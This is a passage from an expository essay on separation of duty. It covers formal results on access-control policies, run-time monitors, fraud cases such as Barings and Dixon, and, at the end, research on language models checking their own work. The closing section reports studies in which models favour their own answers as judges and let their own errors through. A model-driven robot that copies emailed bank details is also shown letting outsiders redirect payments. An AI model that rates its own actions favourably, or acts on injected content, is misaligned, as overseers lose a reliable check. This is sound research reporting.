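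Li and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once somebody names the people involved, but nobody knows a method of finding violations that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof uses the set covering problem, which asks whether *B* sets from a given collection can cover a list of items. In the proof, each item is a permission, each set is a user with those permissions, and *k* = *B* + 1. The users violate the policy exactly when *B* of the sets cover the list. A fast way to check every policy would therefore also solve every set covering problem quickly, and set covering is known to be NP-complete.

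Exclusions are much easier to check because each one concerns a single user's roles. When Ann gets a new role, the program only has to check Ann's roles. But someone must first establish that the exclusions enforce the policy, and Li and colleagues proved that this is coNP-complete too, even in the simplest case, where *k* = 2 and each exclusion concerns two roles. They found this "quite surprising", since the literature had relied on exclusions for years.

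The difficulty is that several roles can supply the same permission. A loophole exists if one user may have a combination of roles that together supply everything the task needs. Li and colleagues showed how to write the search for a loophole as a logical formula. For Ann's company, let *B*, *A* and *H* stand for "the user is a buyer", "the user is an approver" and "the user has the holiday cover role". The formula is

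*B* ∧ (*A* ∨ *H*) ∧ ¬(*B* ∧ *A*),

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The user needs *B* to create orders and either *A* or *H* to approve them, and the exclusion forbids *B* and *A* together. The formula is true if *B* and *H* are true and *A* is false, so a buyer with the holiday cover role can do both steps.

Programs called SAT solvers can usually find such solutions quickly, although some formulas are too hard for them. The administrator has to repeat the search only when a role's permissions or the role hierarchy changes, not when the company hires somebody. The size of the search depends on the number of roles, which is usually much smaller than the number of users. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles.

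### What role exclusions cannot enforce

Sometimes a rule against combining roles cannot enforce separation of duty. Suppose a task should require three people, but two roles together contain all the permissions it needs. Two employees with one role each can complete the task without breaking the rule, assuming neither role includes another role. The administrator has to split up the roles before such a rule can work.

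In other cases exclusions work but forbid too much. Suppose a task needs five roles and the policy requires three people. The administrator can forbid anyone to have more than two of the five roles. Any two people then have at most four roles between them, so they need a third person. But this also stops Ann from having three roles while Bob and Carol have one each, which also takes three people.

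The administrator could instead pick three of the roles and forbid anyone to hold more than one of them. There are ten ways to pick the three, and each restricts different people. Li and colleagues proved that, if each role has at least one member, exclusions can exactly match a requirement of *k* people for *n* roles only when *k* is 2 or *k* equals *n*. For values of *k* in between, they generate the least restrictive single exclusions and let the administrator choose.

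### Bob changes jobs

Checking permissions in advance does not solve the problem of promotions either. In Li and colleagues' example, Bob places an order. The administrator then replaces his permission to order goods with permission to authorise payments, and Bob pays for his own order. He never had both permissions at once, so checking his permissions on any day would have found nothing wrong.

Li and colleagues suggest finishing or cancelling every open task that involves a permission before taking the permission away from anyone. For Bob's move, the company would have to do this for all its open orders, including those he never worked on. In an earlier conference version, Li, Bizri and Tripunitara (2004) proposed the narrower condition that a user must not be taking part in any open task when he receives a new permission. This would delay Bob's move only until the company had dealt with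 his own orders, but the company would need a record of who worked on what to identify them. Their remaining suggestion is to keep a history for the affected orders, which the company would need anyway to enforce the policy at run time.

### Li and Wang's algebra

A minimum number of people says nothing about their qualifications. Li and Wang (2008), in *Beyond Separation of Duty*, therefore devised an algebra whose expressions specify which sets of people may complete a task. One of their examples is

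(Manager ⊙ Accountant) ⊗ Treasurer.

The sign ⊙ requires both a manager and an accountant, but one person may be both. The sign ⊗ also requires what is on each side of it, but nobody may count toward both sides, so the treasurer must be someone other than the manager and the accountant.

Suppose Ann is a manager, Bob is an accountant, and Carol is both an accountant and a treasurer. Ann and Carol have all three qualifications between them, but they do not satisfy the expression, because Carol has to count as the treasurer and that leaves nobody to be the accountant. Ann, Bob and Carol together satisfy it. If the company replaced ⊗ with ⊙, Ann and Carol would be enough.

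Everyone who takes part must fill a place in the expression, so adding a clerk to the group would violate it. Li and Wang chose this rule because ordinary language is ambiguous. "The task requires two accountants" could mean exactly two accountants and nobody else, two accountants and any number of other people, or at least two people who are all accountants. Their algebra has a different expression for each meaning.

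An expression describes the people who perform a task, but not who did which step. A rule that purchases need two different people, written All ⊗ All, is satisfied if Ann creates and approves order 7 and Bob pays for it. History-based separation has the same weakness when the task includes payment. To prevent this, the company would have to apply the expression only to creating and approving.

Li and Wang intended this division of labour. In their example, a security officer at a company that shares classified documents with business partners decides that at least two managers must be involved. She does not need to know how the company handles documents. A system designer, who does know, starts with four steps: receiving a request, retrieving the document, preparing it and sending it. He then adds two approvals by different managers before the document is retrieved. He also requires the same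 coordinator to receive the request and send the document, to give the partner better service, not for security. Li and Wang did not give a way to verify that such a process complies with the officer's expression, and left that to future work.

### What a monitor can enforce

Checking at run time also has limits. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors, which are programs that track another program's actions and stop it when it is about to violate a policy. A monitor can base its decision on the program's past actions and its next one, but not on what the program will do later. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

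A safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens. The rule must judge each sequence of actions by itself, and every sequence that breaks it must do so at a definite point, after which no later action can undo the violation.

"No one both creates and approves the same order" has both features. If Ann creates order 7 on Monday and approves it on Friday, the sequence breaks the rule when she approves it, and no later action can change the fact that she did both. The monitor can therefore prevent every violation by refusing the action that would complete it. Basin and colleagues (2012), who refined Schneider's account, also give history-based access control as an example of a policy that a monitor can enforce.

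"Somebody eventually approves every order" is not a safety property. However long order 7 has been waiting, somebody could still approve it tomorrow, so the monitor can never detect a violation. A deadline of two days would make the rule a safety property, but the monitor still could not enforce it, because it cannot stop time or make Bob approve the order.

A monitor that only watches actions also cannot enforce Clark and Wilson's suggestion to choose approvers at random. If Bob approves five of Ann's orders in a row, the sequence of approvals is the same whether he was drawn at random each time or Ann picked him.

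A monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces a looser one, so the object-based rule and the fixed list both prevent Ann from approving her own order.

### An automaton for one order

Schneider described monitors as security automata, which are sets of states with rules for moving between them. In his simplest example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton has two states, "has not read a file" and "has read a file", and the second has no rule that allows sending. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program. If the current state has a rule for the next action, the monitor allows the action and changes the state. Otherwise it stops the program.

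Here is an automaton for order 7, where *u* is any employee:

| Current state | Permitted action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| New | *u* creates the order | Created by *u* |
| Created by *u* | Anyone except *u* approves it | Approved |
| Approved | Anyone pays | Paid |
| Paid | None | None |

When Ann creates the order, the automaton moves from "new" to "created by Ann". That state has no rule for an approval by Ann, so the monitor refuses if she tries to approve the order. Bob's approval moves the automaton to "approved", and then anyone may pay. In a purchasing system, the monitor can refuse a single request instead of shutting down the whole program, and Schneider did not consider this difference material.

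Order 8 has its own automaton, which is not affected by what happens to order 7. Schneider shows that monitors can be combined this way, so that the system blocks an action if any automaton rejects it.

The company can also write the decision as a test on *D*(*u*, *o*), the set of actions that *u* has already performed on order *o*. The program allows *u* to perform action *a* only if

{create, approve} ⊈ *D*(*u*, *o*) ∪ {*a*}.

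The new action must not complete the forbidden pair. When Ann asks to approve order 7, *D*(Ann, order 7) is {create}. Adding "approve" would complete the pair, so the program refuses. After allowing an action, the program adds it to *D*(*u*, *o*). This test enforces only separation, whereas the automaton also enforces the sequence of steps.

Schneider lists several things a monitor depends on. Ann must not be able to change its stored state, for example by replacing "created by Ann" with "created by Carol". Every relevant action must also reach the monitor, correctly described. He warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and a policy about sending has to cover them all. In Ann's company, changing an order's status directly in the database has to count as approving it.

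#### How much the monitor has to remember

In a company of three employees, the automaton for one order has six states: one for each possible creator, plus "new", "approved" and "paid". Three bits can store the current state. With 1,000 employees there are 1,003 states, which fit in 10 bits. A practical program might use 8 bytes for the order number, 4 for the creator and 1 for the stage. At 13 bytes per order, a million open orders would take 13 megabytes, plus the space for any database index used to find them.

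Crampton had worried that history tables would be too slow for large systems, but for this rule, at least, the program needs very little of the history. Schneider pointed out that some policies need an ever-growing amount of memory, but he expected real ones to need only a modest amount.

The estimate goes up if employees can edit each other's orders. If Carol creates order 7 and Ann changes the price, Ann should not approve it either, so the program has to remember everyone who has worked on the order. One bit for each of 1,000 employees comes to 125 bytes per order, or 125 megabytes for a million orders. The program must also keep these names after an approval, in case somebody changes the price again and the order needs another one. It can drop them once the company has paid, provided that nobody can reopen the order. (Auditors will still want the full log.)

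### Checking and recording as one step

Schneider's automaton allows an action and changes state in a single step. A program that checks the history first and adds to it later can wrongly allow the second of two requests that arrive close together, because it may check the second before recording the first.

Suppose Carol has created order 7, and nobody who has edited an order may approve it. Ann opens two windows. She changes the price in one and approves the order in the other at almost the same moment.

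| Time | Request to change the price | Request to approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program finds that Ann has not approved order 7 | |
| 2 | | The program finds that Ann has not edited order 7 |
| 3 | The program changes the price and records the change | |
| 4 | | The program approves the order and records the approval |

Both checks were correct when the program made them, but Ann has still approved a price she set herself. She could do this deliberately by sending the two requests repeatedly until the timing worked.

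To prevent this, the program must check and record in one indivisible step, so that no other request about order 7 can come in between. It could lock the order when it starts the check and release it after writing the record. The approval would then have to wait until after time 3, and its check would find Ann's edit. The program only needs to lock order 7, so Bob can work on order 8 in the meantime. If a rule covers several objects, such as an order and its invoice, the program has to lock them all.

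The action also belongs in the same step. Suppose the program changes the price for Ann and then crashes before recording who did it. When it restarts, the history contains no edit by Ann, so she can approve the order. Researchers have measured record loss in a 2026 system. A database can usually guarantee that the change and the record either both survive or are both lost, but it can't do this for a payment made through a bank's website. There it is safer to write the record first. If the payment then fails, the history will contain an action that never happened, and the program may wrongly refuse somebody later, but the error won't let anyone complete both actions in a forbidden pair.

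### Enforcement in a workflow system

Many companies already process orders with a workflow system, which is software that stores a description of the process, opens a separate record for each order, and works out which step comes next and who may do it. Botha and Eloff built separation of duty into a small workflow system in 2001.

In Botha and Eloff's design, each employee has a worklist of pending steps. The system builds it from the steps that the employee's role permits, leaving out any that would cause a conflict given what has already happened to that order. It then adds the steps that the employee has already accepted. When the employee selects a step, the system checks again, because permissions may have changed since it built the list. It then gives the employee only the role that the step requires, and removes that role when the employee finishes or suspends the work.

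A test of the design used three managers called Tom, Dick and Harry, any of whom could normally complete and approve purchase orders. Tom and Dick were brothers, so the administrator had registered them as conflicting users. After Tom completed an order, the approval appeared on Harry's worklist but not on Tom's or Dick's. The system treated the brothers as one person for that order only, so either could approve an order that Harry had created. This is more flexible than the constraint in RCL 2000, under which Jack may not be a buyer at all if his brother John is one.

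In the original role hierarchy, the accounts payable manager inherited everything a stock controller could do. If the administrator declared those two roles in conflict, a manager could not approve an order without also activating the stock controller role. Botha and Eloff had to add a separate "approver" role that contained only the permissions the approval step needed.

Producing the worklists also took a lot of computation, because the system had to check each employee against the lists of conflicts and the history of every open order. Storing the worklists would have meant updating them whenever an order moved to its next step. Botha and Eloff left this problem unsolved, and they had not tried the design in a commercial workflow product.

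The check at selection matters more for security. An out-of-date worklist may show Tom a step he should not perform, but a sound check at selection will stop him from performing it. The system must make that check and record his acceptance of the step in one indivisible operation, for the same reason that applied to Ann's edit and approval.

### Turning expressions into monitors

Li and Wang described how a system could enforce their expressions at run time. The system keeps a list of everyone who has worked on an order. Before another person acts, it checks that the people on the list and the new person, perhaps with some others, could still satisfy the expression. At the last step, the people on the list must satisfy it.

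Suppose the company adopts the expression (Manager ⊙ Accountant) ⊗ Treasurer for its three-step orders. Carol creates order 7 and Ann approves it. If either of them also pays, the final list is Ann and Carol, who do not satisfy the expression. The system therefore accepts only Bob's payment. (Whether enough staff remain to finish a task is a separate computational problem, which Crampton (2004) studied in *On the Satisfiability of Constraints in Workflow Systems*.)

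To make these decisions, the system needs to know which steps are left as well as the expression. Testing a list of people against a complicated expression can also take a lot of computation. Li and Wang observed that organisations usually write constraints on the steps of a workflow instead, as the designer did for the classified documents.

*Dynamic Enforcement of Abstract Separation of Duty Constraints* (Basin, Burri and Karjoth, 2012) extended the algebra's meaning from sets of people to sequences of actions, so that its expressions could be applied to running workflows. It described the workflows in CSP, a mathematical notation for processes that interact through events. A CSP process specifies which events may come next, much as a state in Schneider's automaton does, so a monitor can follow the process and refuse any step the process does not allow.

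In an earlier paper, Basin, Karjoth and Burri made two changes that made the algebra fit workflows better. They replaced sets with multisets, which can list Ann twice if she performed two steps, where a set would list her only once. They also let people's roles change while a workflow is running, so the monitor does not have to assume that Bob will have the same job throughout an order.

The same researchers built an implementation, which Burri, Karjoth and Basin describe in *Separation of Duties as a Service*. It lets business experts design the workflow while security professionals manage the separation rules, and is meant to help companies adapt quickly when regulations or their own organisation change. But keeping the rules in a separate service makes it harder to record an action and carry it out as one indivisible step. If the service records Bob's approval but the workflow system crashes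 before carrying it out, the two systems will have different records of what has happened to the order.

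## 2002 to 2024: How organisations applied the rule, and how it failed

Most companies encountered separation of duty when an auditor asked about it. In July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 404 requires a listed company's managers to assess every year whether its internal controls over financial reporting are effective. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

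The Act does not list the duties to separate. Managers assess their controls against a recognised framework. Under the usual one, they are expected to separate incompatible duties or find an alternative where separation is impractical. If Ann can both create and approve orders, the auditor considers how far a false order could distort the accounts. The company must disclose a "material weakness" if there is a reasonable possibility that a large misstatement would go uncorrected. A company can therefore let one person handle all of a minor process and still comply.

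### Tables of conflicting permissions

Large companies usually run purchasing, payroll and accounting in one suite of business software. To check it, auditors and administrators use a table of permissions that nobody should hold together. A short one for Ann's company might look like this:

| Permissions held together | What one person could do |
|---|---|
| Create orders and approve orders | Approve a phony order |
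| Change a supplier's bank details and pay orders | Send the money for a genuine order to her own account |
| Pay orders and reconcile the bank statement | Make an extra payment and hide it |

The company's own rule does not cover the second pair. Bob creates order 8, Carol approves it, and the goods are real, but Ann replaces the supplier's account number with her own before she pays.

Somebody has to decide which pairs of permissions belong in the table. Four permissions make 6 pairs, and 500 make 124,750. The software then lists every user who holds both permissions in a listed pair, much as in Jansen's version of operational separation. Ann appears on the list even if she has only approved Bob's orders. Her manager can take a permission away, or accept the conflict and look for violations afterwards, as Kuhn suggested. For example, a monthly report could list orders that the same person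 created and approved.

### Administrators and the two-person rule

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, has one control for separation of duty and another for the two-person rule. Under the separation control, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an organisation must identify and document the duties it wants to separate, then set access permissions to match. The control applies to systems in NIST's moderate and high categories. NIST leaves most of the choice of duties to the organisation, but it does specify that security staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense page. Otherwise an administrator could make Ann an approver for an hour and then delete the evidence. The Missouri Office of Administration's version, *CC Separation of Duties*, gives development, testing, administration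 and IT security as examples of work for different people.

The other control, dual authorisation, covers privileged commands that the organisation selects. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* includes NIST's advice to consider rotating the people who approve these commands, which makes collusion harder. NIST also advises organisations to consider the risk of delay when public safety depends on an immediate response.

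After Edward Snowden, a contractor who worked as a system administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave classified documents to journalists, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress in June 2013 that it would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators. Administrators are a difficult case because they can often reach data without going through the program that enforces the rules. The database administrator's role, for example, let Ann edit an order's status directly. Requiring two administrators for every action would be expensive, so an organisation might reserve the rule for a few dangerous actions, such as copying files to a removable drive.

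### A second reviewer for software changes

Anyone who can change the purchasing program without a second person's approval can also remove its separation rule. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public specification for protecting software from tampering. In the alpha version, SLSA's *Requirements* included two-person review of source code only at the top level. In April 2025, SLSA (2025) reported a proposal to add two-party review as Level 4 of a separate set of source-code levels.

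In its current wording, SLSA's *Source* requires changes to protected branches to be "agreed to by two or more trusted persons prior to submission". A protected branch is a line of the code's development on which the organisation enforces rules, typically the one it releases from. If Ann is a trusted person, she can upload a change and Bob can review it, but if she is an outside contributor, both Bob and Carol must review it.

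The approval covers only the final version. If Ann edits the code after Bob has approved it, somebody must review the edit, which deals with the problem of the price that changes after approval. Approval for one branch also does not carry over to another. The system has to show reviewers clearly what the change would do, but it cannot ensure that Bob reads what it shows. Because any such rule depends on the history, SLSA recommends requiring an administrator and at least one other trusted person to delete any part of that history.

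A "trusted person" must be human. The wording specifies who may upload and review a change, but not how to treat one that an AI agent wrote and a person uploaded.

### Barings: One person on both sides

At a trading firm, the front office makes deals and the back office confirms, records and settles them. If a trader hides a loss, the back office's records should reveal it. Nick Leeson ran both offices at Barings Futures Singapore, a subsidiary of a British merchant bank.

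The official inquiry reported in July 1995. According to the Chancellor's statement in Hansard (1995), the unauthorised trading and its concealment began almost as soon as Leeson arrived in 1992. The cumulative loss passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and had reached £827 million by 27 February 1995, the day after the bank collapsed. The costs of closing his positions brought the loss to £927 million (Reserve Bank of Australia, *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors*, 1995), against recorded group capital of about £350 million.

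Barings' internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that Leeson stop running the back office, but management did not act. Prompt action might have saved the bank, because most of the loss came in its last two months. But putting someone else in charge of the back office would not have been enough if that person still reported to Leeson, the subsidiary's general manager. The Independent quotes the inquiry's finding that he had given staff standing instructions to shred one copy of the records of his secret account, number 88888.

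London could also have caught him, even with no change in Singapore. Head office sent the money that funded his losses without an independent check of the requests. Managers believed they were lending it to clients, and did not ask why the loans exceeded £300 million when the clients had put up only about £31 million in collateral. The inquiry listed clear segregation of duties as one of five lessons for management, along with understanding the business and fixing the weaknesses that auditors find.

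### Société Générale: Checks that followed the procedure

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that Jérôme Kerviel, a trader in its equity derivatives division, had built up huge unauthorised positions, which cost the bank €4.9 billion. eWeek's *Report Suggests Société Générale Bank Controls Subverted* (2008) dates his first unauthorised trades to 2005. Although Kerviel did not run the back office, he made his overall risk look small to the people who checked it by entering fictitious trades that seemed to offset his real ones.

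Société Générale's own inspection department found that those people mostly followed procedure but did not systematically extend their checks beyond what it required. The department thought that a close analysis of cash flows might have exposed the fraud. Unlike a real futures position, an invented one produces no payments as the market moves. The controls did not identify the fraud until 18 January 2008, according to International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth*.

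The names in the records may not have been reliable. In its first public explanation, the bank alleged that Kerviel had used other employees' access codes. The inspectors also saw signs that a trading assistant had colluded with him. Mail & Guardian's *SocGen rogue trader may have had accomplice* (2008) reports that they suspected the assistant, whom they could not question because of the criminal investigation, of entering almost 15% of the fictitious trades. The bank's response included biometric security, which makes it harder to log in as somebody else but would not stop a willing accomplice or prompt a colleague to ask where the cash was.

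### Dixon: Auditors who relied on the comptroller

Rita Crundwell, the comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, stole more than $53 million from the city of about 16,000 people between 1990 and 2012. She opened a bank account in the city's name, moved public money into it through other city accounts, and spent the money on herself and her horse-breeding business. According to federal prosecutors, she showed the city's outside auditors fake State of Illinois invoices to make the transfers look legitimate.

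The auditors worked for a separate firm, but they got their evidence from the person they were checking. They could have asked the state whether it had issued the invoices, or asked the bank for a list of every account in the city's name. In the autumn of 2011, while Crundwell was on long leave, the employee covering for her requested all the city's bank statements and found the account. Crundwell pleaded guilty in 2012, and in 2013 a judge sentenced her to 19 years and 7 months in prison. The city recovered $40 million that year in a settlement with its auditors and its bank.

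The same thing can happen in Ann's company. If Bob approves order 7 after looking only at a price list that Ann typed, the history correctly shows two people, but Bob has learned only what Ann chose to tell him.

### What fraud surveys can show

Three famous cases cannot show how often separation of duty works, because the frauds it prevents are not investigated. The largest regular collection of data comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $104,000, and the typical fraud lasted 12 months before it was detected. Investigators named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in 33% of cases and the override of existing controls in another 19%.

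Separation of duty is not among the 18 controls that ACFE compares. Some of the ones it does include are close relatives:

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 |
| Job rotation or mandatory holidays | $65,000 | $128,000 |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 |

The last row is a reason for caution, because a code of conduct probably does not halve thefts by itself. Organisations with a code also tend to have other controls, and 95% of organisations with at least 100 employees have a code, compared with 57% of smaller ones.

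A bigger problem is that every organisation in the survey suffered a fraud. Suppose a company without separation of duty would have three frauds, of $20,000, $50,000 and $200,000, and only the last involves two people. The median loss is $50,000. If the company separates duties and prevents the two smaller frauds, only the $200,000 fraud is left to report, so the median loss quadruples even though the rule prevented two of the three frauds.

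The figures on collusion are open to the same objection. Two or more people took part in 49% of the cases. The median loss was $55,000 for a lone fraudster, $125,000 for two people and $324,000 for three or more. Accomplices may be getting past controls that would stop one person, or bigger schemes may simply need more people. A rule that stops lone fraudsters will also raise the share of frauds that involve collusion. Many accomplices were outside the organisation (29% were vendors and 11% customers). If Ann's accomplice is the paper supplier, who sends a genuine-looking invoice for an inflated price, Bob may approve it in good faith.

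To estimate how much fraud the rule prevents, researchers would have to follow similar organisations with and without it, including those with no known fraud. They would still miss any undiscovered fraud.

### When there are too few people

Suppose Bob and Carol leave and Ann runs the office alone for an owner who visits once a month. Nobody is left to approve her orders. The owner needs what auditors call a compensating check, which makes up for a missing separation by giving someone else a chance to find any problems afterwards.

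The most useful safeguard is probably to have the bank send its statements directly to the owner. He can pick several payments, telephone the suppliers on numbers he has found himself, and look for the goods in the cupboard. If Ann prepares the folder he reviews, he is in the same position as Dixon's auditors. He can also require her to take two weeks' holiday while a temporary worker does her job, because a fraud that needs daily attention, such as intercepting letters, is hard to continue while she is away.

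These checks happen after the money has gone, so they limit losses more than they prevent them. The owner might approve large payments himself and check the small ones later, accepting the risk of split orders.

Small organisations also often lack such checks. In ACFE's data, 41% of victims with fewer than 100 employees had management review, against 79% of larger ones. Only 16% of the small organisations held surprise audits, and 8% had job rotation or mandatory holidays. Tampering with cheques and payments occurred in 18% of the small organisations' cases and 8% of the others. One person handling both the money and the books would explain that difference, but the survey did not measure this directly.

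### Service accounts and software robots

Companies had automated some of these steps long before language models. A service account is an account that a program uses, with no person logged in. Suppose a program pays every approved order at midnight through the account "batch-pay". The history then records that "batch-pay" paid order 7, but does not identify a person. Ann may have written the program, Bob may have scheduled it, and Carol may know the account's password.

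Service accounts can also hide who acted, as the shared "purchasing" account did. Many business programs connect to their database through a single account, so the database log may show one name for everybody's actions. If the purchasing program doesn't keep its own record of who made each request, nobody can apply the company's rule afterwards.

In the 2010s, companies began to use software robots that operate business programs through the same screens as employees, for example to copy figures from an email into an order form. The company had to decide whose account a robot should use. If the robot logs in as Ann, the history shows her as the creator of orders she may never have seen, though the program will still stop her from approving them. If the robot has its own account, Ann can use it to get round the rule, just as she could with "ann-admin". Letting one robot create orders and another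 approve them does not help if Ann can edit both robots' scripts.

Sandhu's answer in 1990 was to separate the people who maintain the programs. SLSA's definition of a "trusted robot" contains a similar idea. The organisation must authorise the robot for explicitly defined contexts, and nobody may be able to influence its identity or code unilaterally. A robot that meets this definition still does not count as one of the two trusted persons. Instead, the organisation may exempt it from the review rule permanently. The examples include programs that move code between repositories and Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside software that a project uses. (Some legal rules likewise insist on natural persons for certain checks.)

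A permanent exemption is easier to justify for a robot that follows a fixed script. Bob can read the script that copies orders from emails, test it on last month's emails and approve it for every run until somebody changes it. He still has to consider what the emails might contain, because if the robot copies whatever bank details it receives, anyone who can email it can choose where the company's money goes without changing the script.

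## 2023 to 2026: Language models checking their own work

An AI agent has no fixed script that Bob could approve once for every run, as he could for a software robot, so its actions need checking. The easiest checker to use is the model that has just acted. Ann's company could have its purchasing agent create order 7 and then ask it, in the same conversation, whether the order is safe to approve. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Attribution Bias* that coding agents already review their own software changes this way.

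Under the company's separation rule, that review would not count as an approval, because one party did both steps. But it could still be useful, just as it helps Ann to reread an order before she sends it to Bob. Since 2023, researchers have measured how well models review their own work and studied why they miss errors.

### Looking again without outside help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked a model a question, told it to review its answer for problems, and then had it answer again using the review. Each question went through up to two rounds of review and revision. In a separate experiment, they compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as it matched. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics problems and on multiple-choice questions about common sense.

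| Model and questions | First answer | After two self-reviews | Stopping at the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Self-review lowered the score every time. However, GPT-4 answered only 200 questions of each kind, so its two-point fall on common sense amounts to four questions. On mathematics, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed its answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The models could not reliably tell which answers needed changing. The scores in the last column are higher because the models were never asked to reconsider a right answer and got extra attempts at the wrong ones.

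Some earlier reports of successful self-review had a simpler explanation. On one writing test, the request to review the text contained more informative instructions than the original request. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the original request, the first attempt scored 81.8 and self-review lowered the score to 75.1. If Ann's agent orders the right size of paper only after a review request that mentions the size, the company could have included the size in the original request.

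They also had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate mathematics problems. The copies produced six answers in the first round of debate and reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. Taking the most common of six separate answers did slightly better, at 85.3%, so the benefit seems to have come from having more answers rather than from the criticism.

These results are for models from 2023. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites several methods that improve self-correction, including training models to do it.

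### Models that prefer their own text

A checker often has to judge quality, for example when it compares two quotations for the same goods. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models judge fairly when comparing their own work with others'. Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarised news articles from two collections. Each model then compared one of its summaries with one by another model or a person, without being told who had written which. The models chose their own summaries disproportionately often. When asked in a separate prompt which summary it had written, GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time.

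Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both models were right more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. The researchers took this as evidence that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledged that a correlation could not prove it.

There are at least three reasons why a model might give its own work a better mark:

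- **Its work is better.** A strong model should prefer its own answer to a weak model's answer if its own is correct.
- **The style is familiar.** The model may favour wording like its own, whoever wrote it.
- **It has already made a choice.** Once the agent has picked a supplier, its later judgements may follow from that choice.

In the summary experiment, each judge received the summaries as new material, not as its own earlier messages. An earlier choice in the same conversation therefore cannot explain the result, but better work or a familiar style could.

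### When the model's answer really is better

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where the researchers could check which answer was correct. Strong models preferred their own answers more often than weak ones did, and were usually right to do so. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models being compared had solved, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer.

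But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose the company's agent and another model each draft 100 orders, and in every pair exactly one draft is correct. The agent's draft is correct 90 times. If it picks its own draft in all 90 of these cases and in 8 of the other 10, it is right in 90 of the 98 cases where it prefers its own work. But it also lets through 8 of its 10 mistakes, which the company wanted a checker to catch.

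A model that prefers its own wrong answer may just be unable to judge answers to that question. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose that answer just as often, it was not favouring itself. They reproduced four earlier studies and found that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline.

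In the summary experiment, the effect disappeared. On one collection of articles, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a 49% chance of being better, but it gave other models' inferior summaries an even higher chance. This result is based on only 59 summaries, and another model, GPT-5, decided which ones were inferior. A bias remained on factual questions, where Qwen2.5-72B was 19 percentage points more likely to choose its own wrong answer than another model's.

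The 10.4% figure concerns the cause of the errors, not the harm they do. If the agent approves its own order with the wrong price because it can't tell what the price should be, the company overpays just as much as if the agent had favoured its own work.

### When the style is familiar

Perplexity is one measure of how familiar a text is to a model. It is low when the model can predict the text well, as it usually can with text it wrote itself. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that most of the judges tested gave higher marks to texts with low perplexity, whether or not the judges had written them.

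Familiarity does not seem to fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found it when looking only at the outputs most predictable to each judge. The ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was 1.48 for programming problems but only 1.03 for health questions.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to hide which model had written each answer. Five models answered questions about long passages and explained their reasoning, then judged pairs of answers. When the researchers replaced two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms, the judge recognised it less often and chose a competitor's correct answer more often. The same replacements had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so worse wording was not the main cause of the change.

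Mahbub and Feng then removed all differences in style by having each judge paraphrase the competitor's answer in the judge's own style. Self-preference went back up. The answers now differed only in what they claimed, and the judges chose the claim they agreed with. Disguising order 7 would fail in the same way if the agent had misread the price, because the rewritten order would contain the same price.

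Models sometimes share a preference for model-written text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 choices by five models between a human-written and a model-written description of a product, research paper or film. The models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although the experiment could have missed an effect of three points or less. But every model preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, in 77% to 95% of choices, whereas human judges preferred them in only 36%. A supplier with a model-written catalogue might therefore have an advantage with Ann's agent, whichever model the agent uses.

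### The same action, as the model's own or as new material

Khullar and colleagues kept the action the same and changed only where it appeared in the conversation. This rules out better work and familiar style as explanations, since the model judges exactly the same text each time. They compared three arrangements:

1. The user starts a new conversation, presents the action as new material and asks the model to rate it.
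2. The action appears in the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.
3. The model produces the action and rates it in a single response.

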